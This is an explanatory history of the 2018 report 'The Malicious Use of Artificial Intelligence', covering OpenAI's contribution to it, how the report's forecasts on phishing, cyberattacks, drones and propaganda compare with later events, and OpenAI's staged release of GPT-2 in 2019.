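# OpenAI and the 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"

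## How the report was written and what OpenAI contributed, 2015 to 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, is a roughly 100-page report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use artificial intelligence (AI) to harm people, and what researchers and lawmakers could do about it. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, campaign groups and companies. Three worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later built ChatGPT. OpenAI was then a non-profit a little over two years old and published most of its research. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should continue to publish so openly.

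"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" defines malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a program that searches software for flaws can help both the software's defenders and its attackers. Openness norms are a research field's shared expectations about publishing papers, code and trained models. In 2018, the norms in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems improve through experience, strongly favoured publishing, and many papers came with their source code. A developer can also release the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

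### What OpenAI had said about openness

When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, it promised that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world. The best-known sentence of the announcement has two versions. In the one now on OpenAI's website, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy that Conn (2015) posted on launch day in *OpenAI Announced* has "as is possible safely", as does the quotation published the next day in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Somebody evidently removed "safely", and with it the founders' condition, perhaps within a week, since the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter version on 17 December.

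The founders had been less careful in conversation. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chair with Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether that would empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs in many hands would probably keep the occasional bad actor in check, whereas nothing could stop a bad actor who owned a single AI far stronger than all the others. So the founders had a theory of malicious use from the start, which assumed that wide distribution helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues left open which side would have the advantage in the long run.

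Alexander objected to the plan for a different reason. He feared that a careless developer would download a published design and switch it on while more careful people were still testing theirs. He was hardly worried about misuse, and thought it would be good news if anyone at all could control the first superhuman AI. He granted that openness makes most sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, so his objection is only as strong as the case that AI will improve quickly and be hard to control.

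OpenAI's leaders were discussing much the same argument within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk and others about an article on this danger. The argument was that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

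OpenAI (2024) published this exchange eight years later in response to a lawsuit by Musk, and its main text quoted the sentence without its ending. The fuller wording in UPI (2024) adds that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term as a way to recruit people.

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit that same month, which Futurism reproduced, a user raised the danger of bad actors and asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, replied that only the mission was fixed and that "everything else is a tactic". He said that being "quite open" produced the best results for the moment, but that OpenAI would "prioritize safety given an irreconcilable conflict". Sutskever added that if the laboratory ever found something that made it easy to build malicious systems, it would be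 "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". These public answers were milder than Sutskever's email, because they treated becoming less open as a possible necessity, while in the email he expected it. Altman's words to Levy a few weeks earlier could support a charge that OpenAI broke a promise, but OpenAI could cite Brockman's reply in its defence.

OpenAI also sought researchers to work on covert misuse of AI. The first problem in its 2016 call for researchers, *Special projects*, is how to detect whether someone is secretly using a breakthrough AI system.

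In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation, recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, in an arrangement that also gave its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. Its staff explained that they had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly, because institutions might need to keep some major breakthroughs secure against misuse or accidents. They wrote that OpenAI's more recent statements fitted this view better. One of their sources was a mission page where OpenAI said it expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for keeping technologies private where there were safety concerns.

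OpenAI's leaders had the idea of withholding research before anyone began drafting the 2018 report, so it did not come from the report. By their own account, they did not yet have formal processes for doing so.

### The Oxford workshop and the list of authors

The report began at a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Its chairs were Brundage, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Both institutes study threats to humanity as a whole, and they organised the workshop with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

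The list of participants has 36 names. On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on little-explored risks. They then split into groups to discuss security domains and attack scenarios, and later to look for defences. A smaller group returned on the second day. They agreed that somebody should produce a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable so the writers would know where to concentrate. Brundage, Avin and others drafted the report from the workshop notes and their own research, then sent the draft to everyone who had attended and to other specialists. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, paid for part of the work.

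The workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Brundage and colleagues do not report the vote count, and they warn that some participants may not endorse the findings. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published record whether OpenAI's people argued for or against the ideas on restricting publication, or kept quiet.

Two participants in the Oxford workshop came from OpenAI, Jack Clark (strategy and communications) and Dario Amodei (a researcher). Michael Page attended for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and had moved to OpenAI by the time the report came out. Google, DeepMind and Microsoft also had staff at the workshop, but none of them became authors. OpenAI was the only big AI research laboratory with its name on the report. Of the 26 authors, 16 had attended the workshop, and the ten who had not included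 two from the security company Endgame.

The names are listed in order of contribution. Clark is third, directly behind the two leaders, Page is 23rd, and Amodei is 26th and last. Amodei's position therefore reflects the smallest contribution, although in many sciences the last place goes to the senior person who directed the work. A reader might easily mistake him for that person because he later co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic. Oxford and Cambridge led the project, and OpenAI supplied one major contributor and two lesser ones.

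Brundage, the lead author, joined OpenAI later in 2018. Helen Toner, the fourth author, worked at Open Philanthropy at the time and later joined OpenAI's board. She resigned in 2023 after supporting an effort to remove Altman (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute already shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, which hoped to improve the connections between them. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. In a circle this small, it is hard to tell whether an idea passed from the report to OpenAI or the other way, or whether the same few people had held it all along.

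### What the authors left out

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm, in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises someone else's AI system, to undermine another party's security. They limited the report to technologies that already existed, at least as early research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, by about the start of 2023. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political categories.

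*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not cover accidents, which belonged to the separate field of AI safety. That field tries to make systems do what their designers and users intend, and Amodei had already co-written a well-known paper in it, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The report also excluded mass unemployment and other indirect effects, as well as dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as developers who cut corners on safety because they are racing each other, or conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too quickly. It called these threats "real, important, and urgent" and left them for further study.

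"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges in a note that much of it can be read under quite different views of what counts as malicious. Surveillance software can be used to catch terrorists or to oppress ordinary citizens, and the report says the difference between legitimate and illegitimate use is sometimes one of degree.

Brundage and colleagues analysed attackers but left out races between developers. Anyone deciding what to publish has to consider both, since a laboratory that releases a powerful system early because a competitor is close behind unintentionally makes malicious use easier.

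Near the end of the report, the 26 co-authors acknowledge "many disagreements" among themselves but don't say what these were about. They expected many of them to last until the threats and the responses unfolded, and did not think this a reason to wait. But they described the work as exploratory, and what they offered on openness was mostly questions for research.

### OpenAI presents the report

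On 20 February 2018, OpenAI published its own account, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI*, by Clark, Page and Amodei. They described "almost a year of sustained work" with the other institutions and retold several of the report's invented scenarios, including one in which attackers use a cleaning robot to carry a bomb to an important person. The report has four main recommendations, and they gave three of them a heading each: acknowledge that AI is dual-use, learn from computer security, and bring more kinds of people into the discussion. Brundage and colleagues' first recommendation, that policymakers should collaborate closely with technical researchers, appears only as a phrase about engaging with policymakers.

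The post is firmer on openness than the report. Brundage and colleagues had asked whether some results should go through a pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers judge what harm a result could do if widely available before they decide how much of it to publish. They had also asked whether such a step would be premature. Clark, Page and Amodei listed it among "potential solutions", along with selective sharing, which means giving sensitive research only to people and organisations that meet set criteria. They did not mention the report's idea of letting customers use a model on its owner's servers without receiving the model itself, which is how OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020. They wrote that OpenAI had spent two years "researching and solidifying our internal policies", but did not describe the policies.

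Two months later, on 18 April 2018, Clark appeared before the US House subcommittee on information technology. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) names the report, cites it in a footnote and reuses its cleaning robot example. He explains dual use with the example of AI technology that diagnoses tumours from x-rays but can also train systems to surveil people.

Clark then argued that traditional control regimes do not seem to apply to AI, because its capabilities are software, spread widely, run on standard hardware, and are developed all over the world. He saw changing developers' ethical norms as the remaining option. He wanted developers to "think twice" before releasing anything that others could easily use for harm, and to look at their own work as an attacker would.

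The facts that defeat regulation in this argument also weaken norms. If developers everywhere can build the same thing, any one of them can ignore the norm and publish it for everyone. Brundage and colleagues had recognized this problem. They thought that limiting the spread of code was unlikely to succeed fully, because compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced actors could steal the code. They still expected a mix of measures to reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

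Clark cited research on biased algorithms as evidence that norms work. Exposure had usually led operators to fix their systems without hard laws. This is a real precedent, but an easier case, because fixing a bias gives the operator a better product, while a researcher who withholds a result gives up some of the credit for it. Clark also told the subcommittee that early work on norms could spare it "reactive regulation". That view suits developers' interests, but he also wanted government to help write the norms and offered to arrange a workshop in Washington on malicious use. He enclosed the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the organisation had just published, in which it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

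## The threats the report forecast, and what has happened since

The case for publishing less AI research relied on a forecast that AI would make attacks cheaper, more frequent and harder to trace. Brundage and colleagues derived this forecast from six properties of AI.

AI is dual-use, because a drone that delivers parcels on its own needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives. It is also efficient and scalable, which the report counts as one property. A trained system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. A face recognition program, for instance, can watch extra cameras for far less than the wages of human watchers. AI can exceed human ability, as it already had at chess and Go. It gives attackers more anonymity and psychological distance, because someone who sends an autonomous weapon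 need not be there or look at the victim. It spreads quickly, and in 2018 researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or alter a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it.

The report forecast three changes unless defences kept up. Existing threats would expand, because cheap, easily copied software would let more people attack more often and make it worthwhile to attack victims who were not worth the trouble before. New threats would appear, such as convincing imitations of a particular person's voice, swarms of drones that no human team could steer, and attacks on AI systems themselves. The typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

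This reasoning implies that threats would get worse but not how much worse, because efficiency and scale help defenders too. The report put no probabilities on its scenarios and warned that some might never happen. Its five-year horizon only limited which technologies it considered, so an attack that became practical in 2025 can count as late, but one that never happened is hardly a failed forecast.

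### Spear phishing

The report's main example of an expanding threat is spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message tailored to one victim. Ordinary phishing sends the same crude message to everybody and makes money through volume. Spear phishing works better, but attackers could send fewer messages because they had to choose each victim, research the victim's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible.

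Automating the labour makes it profitable to attack less valuable victims. An attack is profitable if the money taken, multiplied by the chance of success, is more than the cost of the message. Suppose, for illustration, that a hand-written message costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten. Only victims worth over $500 are then worth attacking. If software cuts the cost to 5 cents with the same success rate, the threshold falls to 50 cents. Even if the software wrote less well than a human and succeeded only one time in a hundred, the threshold would be $5.

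The sum leaves out the cost of moving stolen money, and people may grow warier as such messages multiply. But it shows that a large enough fall in cost outweighs a modest loss of quality, and experiments have found little loss. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested emails on 101 people who had agreed to take part. Old scam emails from online databases got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and AI emails with some human help got 56%. The two-point difference is meaningless with so few participants, but the gap between 12% and 54% is large. Several studies a year earlier had found that AI still needed human help to match the experts.

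*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a much larger study, of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written messages that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

A click doesn't always lead to a theft, and researchers can't ethically steal money to find out how much they could get. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead measured how suspicious people found AI-written and real phishing emails. The forecast about quality came true, though about two years after the report's horizon if the test is full automation at an expert's level. Click rates don't show whether fraudsters now target 50-cent victims.

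### Digital attacks

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. The demonstrations they cited came from well-intentioned researchers, such as a program from the security company ZeroFox that wrote tailored tweets and got many people to click a link. In a survey at the security conference Black Hat, 62% of respondents expected somebody to use AI in an attack within 12 months. Nobody can check this prediction because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, outsiders often cannot tell whether AI, simple automation or a person did the work.

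The report forecast that AI would let an attacker of given skill carry out more kinds of attacks, more often and on a larger scale. In one scenario, AI gets better at finding flaws in software. Big companies use it to secure their systems, but after a year or two criminals start using it too and release WannaLaugh, a program that locks people's devices and demands €300 to unlock them. It mostly fails on up-to-date computers but works on older phones and household gadgets. Tens of millions of people have to pay, and the emergency countermeasures wreck millions more devices.

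The report listed existing defences against this, including bounties for people who report flaws, large shared systems such as Google's spam filter, and machine learning that detects unusual behaviour on a network. It also supported responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a program's makers about a flaw privately so that they can fix it before attackers learn of it.

Criminals and spies did take up AI, though modestly at first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) describes attackers adding AI to their existing tools rather than building new methods around it. By early 2026 its role had grown. Cisco Talos, a security research group, discovered a Chinese-speaking criminal gang that used AI-generated plans and scripts at several stages of real break-ins. Talos judged that this let the gang attack on a larger scale with less expertise,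 which is almost exactly what the 2018 report forecast.

Events in October 2026 resembled the opening of WannaLaugh. PHP is a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers noticed several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the big web hosting companies got the fixes before the public release on 21 October.

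*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Millions more followed, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none had yet worked, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Japanese banks still went offline, so here too some of the disruption came without a successful attack. By 26 October one network of decoy servers had logged over 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, but there was still no report of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had also recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack.

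Those reports lagged behind events. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign in which, according to the security firm Dream, a suspected Chinese group broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The group narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. It did little to most of the firewalls it breached and concentrated on two that seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

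This is the fine targeting that the report forecast, although an ordinary search engine for internet devices produced the initial list. Dream found signs that the attackers had installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It is less clear how much of the work the AI did. Dream also cited the Chinese models, along with the attackers' language and other tools, as evidence that the attackers were Chinese. The use of Chinese models is fairly weak evidence because people anywhere can use them, and this supports the forecast that attacks would become harder to trace.

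The defenders deserve only part of the credit for the calm. Whittaker thinks the secrecy before the release probably protected many servers, but also that everyone got lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In July, by contrast, attackers studied the published fix for a flaw in WordPress, the website software, and reached mass exploitation in under 48 hours, according to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild*. The PHP trouble did not end in October, because another flaw reopened the same line of attack a month later, according to Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*. On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

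The report's general forecast about digital security has come true, though later than the Black Hat audience expected. AI helps people find and exploit flaws, and less skilled attackers can do more with it. The PHP flaws did not cause the epidemic described in the report's scenario.

### Physical attacks

The report's main concern about physical attacks was that autonomy would let one person or a small group do damage that had once required an army. The authors noted that the Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with human-piloted drones, and that anyone could download software for recognising faces, navigating and coordinating a swarm. They expected the gap between attack and defence to grow in the near term, because defending against cheap drones was expensive.

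The cleaning robot in OpenAI's blog post comes from this part of the report. In the full scenario, it enters Germany's finance ministry among the ministry's own robots of the same brand and sweeps the floors with them until it recognises the minister. Investigators trace it to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, but can trace it no further. The scenario combines several of the six properties, especially anonymity.

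"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" identified several ways to prevent drone attacks. DJI had about 70% of the consumer drone market, so regulators could set standards at the point of manufacture. Governments could require owners to register their drones, and manufacturers could program drones to stay away from airports. Police in rich countries already controlled explosives fairly well. Radar, nets and lasers could protect an airport or a military base, but they were too expensive to put around every crowded street.

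The forecast would be confirmed if small groups attacked with drones that find their own targets, but there is little evidence of this so far. More drone attacks alone would not confirm it, since human pilots were already carrying them out in 2018. A state carried out the best-known drone raid of 2025. In June, Ukraine's security service smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked air bases with them. The raid showed that cheap aircraft can get past expensive defences, as the report expected, but it took a government agency and long preparation.

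If the software was already free in 2018, lack of software was probably not what held terrorists back. Getting explosives, planning attacks and avoiding arrest may be greater obstacles, and AI helps less with those. This is a reason to doubt the forecast, but it doesn't refute it. The report gives no date by which such attacks should be common and no number that would count as many, so the forecast can't be scored.

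### Political manipulation and surveillance

Brundage and colleagues made three political forecasts. Forged video would become good enough to undermine trust in real recordings and help guilty people dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Propagandists would send each voter in a closely contested district a message tailored to them. Authoritarian governments, which already collected more data than they could afford to examine, would use AI to go through it.

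In the surveillance scenario, a man named Avinash is angry about corruption. He posts long rants online, then buys smoke bombs and materials for a protest sign. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. When Avinash objects, the officer replies that nobody can argue with 99.9% accuracy.

The report proposed several defences: tools that detect forgeries or prove where a recording came from, encryption, better education and, above all, action by the big online platforms. Reddit had just taken such action against deepfakes, face-swapped pornographic videos that spread on the site in late 2017 while the authors were writing. They thought the crackdown had probably slowed the spread somewhat. The report offered much less against governments that spy on their own citizens, a problem it called "even more daunting".

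Propagandists have adopted AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Before Germany's 2025 election, according to The Decoder, a Russian campaign used ChatGPT to write German posts for a Telegram channel and an X account with over 27,000 followers. But using the tools doesn't make propaganda effective, and a follower count doesn't show how anybody voted. In a 2026 report on Chinese campaigns against American data centres and tariffs, OpenAI called the data centre campaign significant, but not because of any apparent effect on public opinion.

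OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, shows in more detail what AI contributed to two campaigns. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. They also used it for office work, such as writing updates for their bosses, as Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

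The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also posted AI-written comments in bulk on social media, and Antoniuk reports that these appeared to draw little attention.

The campaign that relied on real employees did better than the mass-produced comments, which mostly failed. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI can only report on the customers it catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use several companies' models, so no single company sees a whole operation. Still, in these cases AI made familiar propaganda cheaper to run, rather than producing the automated, personalised persuasion that the 2018 report forecast.

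The forecast that propagandists would use AI came true. The stronger claim that this would change what people believe or how they vote remains unproven, as does the fear that people would stop trusting real video. As with spear phishing, AI can cut the labor costs of surveillance, since a government that no longer has to pay an official to read each message can afford to read everyone's. But the surveillance forecast is even harder to judge, because a successful system leaves few traces and nobody can count the protests it prevented.

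### Attack against defence

Brundage and colleagues expected defences to prevail where the solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited the incentives of those who had to act. They thought securing people against manipulation would probably be much harder than securing computers, and that any balance between attack and defence would be short-lived.

The PHP episode met most of the conditions for a good defence. There was a definite fix, researchers had an established way to report flaws, and hosting companies had strong reasons to install the patch. Large providers did about as well as the authors could have hoped, but small organisations with old servers fared worse. The report had anticipated this, warning that poorer states, small firms and individuals would depend on protection that others built in or sold cheaply.

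Incentives were weaker further up the chain. Whittaker notes that bug reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while its number of contributors stays roughly constant, and that the largest technology companies do not pay for their share of use. Even well-intentioned use of AI makes this worse, because a person must check and repair each flaw it finds.

The report's view of manipulation covers two different tasks, getting someone to click a link and getting someone to change their politics, and the evidence is much stronger for the first. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* concludes that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders. The click rates show that people are easy to fool, but as *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* points out, a click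 alone often fails to compromise a victim's system, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. Where this works, defence depends on software instead of human judgement, and the report's authors thought defenders could win that kind of problem, but no similar fix is available for a voter who believes a forged document.

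## The report's proposals on openness and their first test, GPT-2, 2018 to 2019

When defenders have no software fix to install, developers can still slow the spread of a tool attackers would use. Brundage and colleagues treated this idea cautiously and left it out of their four main recommendations. They advised policymakers to work closely with technical researchers and to avoid rules that hold back research unless the benefits justify doing so. They wanted researchers to consider misuse when choosing what to work on, and to warn the relevant people when they could foresee harm. They also wanted to borrow practices from computer security, especially red teaming, in which an organisation deliberately attacks its own systems to find their weaknesses. Finally, they hoped to bring ethicists, businesses and the general public into the discussion.

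The advice to policymakers and researchers came from a worry among participants in Oxford that two problems would make each other worse. Lawmakers who didn't understand AI might write bad rules, and researchers might avoid the subject of misuse for fear of attracting such rules or damaging the field's reputation and funding.

Brundage and colleagues listed the possibility of researchers publishing less as an area for further research, not as one of their four recommendations. They said they wanted to start a discussion rather than propose a specific solution.

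### Degrees of openness

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described openness as a scale. At one end, a laboratory only announces in vague terms what its system can do. Further along, it publishes pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer can't run. At the far end, it releases working source code, the trained model and a tutorial. Many groups already stopped partway, for example by publishing code without the settings that make it work well. The more a laboratory shares, the less skill others need to reproduce its result. Someone with only the announcement must work out the method, while someone with the trained model just has to run it. Sharing less therefore keeps out less skilled attackers, but it also slows honest researchers.

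Researchers would use a pre-publication risk assessment to choose a point on this scale. The report's example is software that imitates a particular person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was about to offer as a service. Computer security researchers already often publish a demonstration that an attack is possible instead of a fully working attack program, and prestigious conferences consider such precautions when they judge papers.

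Brundage and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could tell in advance which AI results were dangerous, or how the field would adopt the practice of restricting publication without regulation. Full publication could also help people who test defences. If restricted papers became common, the field would need institutions to withhold them until defences were ready and to make sure the researchers still got credit.

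Central access licensing is the report's name for letting customers use a model without receiving it. The owner can forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it grounds for legal action, and can limit how quickly anyone sends requests. It can also charge for each request. A tiny charge hardly matters to an ordinary customer but could make a million scam emails unprofitable, which would reverse some of the fall in cost on which the report based its spear phishing forecast.

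But honest researchers can't look inside the model either. An attacker might send it enough questions to build a copy from the answers, and as computing gets cheaper, more people can build their own version anyway. The arrangement also gives the owner power that it or its staff might abuse. Some people at the Oxford workshop thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

Under selective sharing, a group of trusted organisations would see a dangerous result first. They could study it together and publish it if they found no harm in doing so. Members might have to show good security, or accept random inspections by one another or by an outside agency. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks through similar groups. Brundage and colleagues asked what the drawbacks might be but gave no answer, though they noted that antivirus firms and large technology companies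 gain an advantage from the knowledge they accumulate.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also suggested learning from other dual-use fields, such as biology, chemistry and nuclear technology. Governments had tried to control encryption through export rules, with poor results. Like encryption, AI consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and can protect as well as harm. The paper suggested that AI should perhaps avoid the same approach.

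The authors' sharpest warning was that misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than the danger required, for instance when a company really wanted to stay ahead of its competitors. Laboratories that withheld results in 2018 usually did it to protect intellectual property. The authors wanted anyone who held something back to give the reasons publicly so that others could judge those reasons. Their model was the biologists' debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous to understand a threat.

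Two months later, in April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, which Clark enclosed with his testimony. In it, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected to do less traditional publishing because of safety and security concerns, while sharing more work on safety, policy and standards. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that draws on anonymous interviews with OpenAI staff, Shevlane writes that no other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument publicly at the time. The Charter did not specify which results OpenAI would hold back, or how.

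### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as its predecessor. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued the story by inventing a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz who had found the unicorns. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

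A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that colleagues grew worried as they experimented with GPT-2 during 2018. Some said OpenAI should not release it before the American midterm elections that November. He also told Shevlane that around the turn of the year he used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and that the samples he posted alarmed people further.

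The staff also had reasons that went beyond GPT-2. In January 2019, Google researchers mentioned writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related design. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and they wanted to shape the discussion first. They also wanted to set an example. The interviewee argued that if the field didn't start changing its publication norms while the effort still seemed "like a big joke", it would not be ready when those norms mattered.

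On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a technical paper, some code and the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. The possible malicious uses it listed were misleading news, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

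At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it began calling the plan a staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and studies their effects between releases. It later revised its parameter counts, so the same models appear under two sets of sizes.

| Release in 2019 | Original count | Revised count |
|---|---|---|
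| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million |
| May | 345 million | 355 million |
| 20 August | 762 million | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion |

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) confirms the date of the last step, when OpenAI also released the code.

Four universities got earlier access to the larger models under a contract summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). A partner could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. This was selective sharing much as the 2018 report had described it. Some partners received only a secure interface for generating text, a very small-scale form of central access.

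The contracts took long negotiations, and every extra partner made a leak more likely. In 2022, for example, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### What OpenAI found

In its August update, OpenAI reported an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist probably would, so the 72% doesn't reflect the model's average output.

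The two researchers then ran a larger test without hand-picking the stories. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers often noticed errors but explained them away, because a story's plausibility mattered more to them than its accuracy. Going from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion also improved credibility less than the previous increase in size. This was a good argument for releasing the 1.5 billion version, since anyone could already download the 774 million one.

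Detecting machine-written text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. In August it reported that automatic detectors were accurate in the low to mid 90s, in percent, but a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. Suppose a website receives a million posts by people and 10,000 by machines in a day. A detector that judges 95% of each kind correctly catches 9,500 of the machine posts but also flags 50,000 posts by people, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9%, it wrongly flags only 1,000.

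An attacker can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, one detector's accuracy dropped to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly. A detector called Grover flagged only a small percentage of the resulting texts as fake, but it almost never flagged human writing. The researchers thought such a detector could still be of some use, because if it flags even one or two posts in a hundred from the same account, there is reason to suspect a machine.

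OpenAI also monitored public forums where people organise hate and disinformation campaigns. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no working tools, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the release had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning had drawn the interest of some of the people it was worried about. OpenAI learned nothing from the forums about governments or sophisticated criminals, who don't plan in public.

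### The argument over withholding

Many researchers thought withholding the model was futile because others would soon build the same thing. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that some could, but argued that withholding it would limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the issue. In August it reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size model. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger and more controllable model in September.

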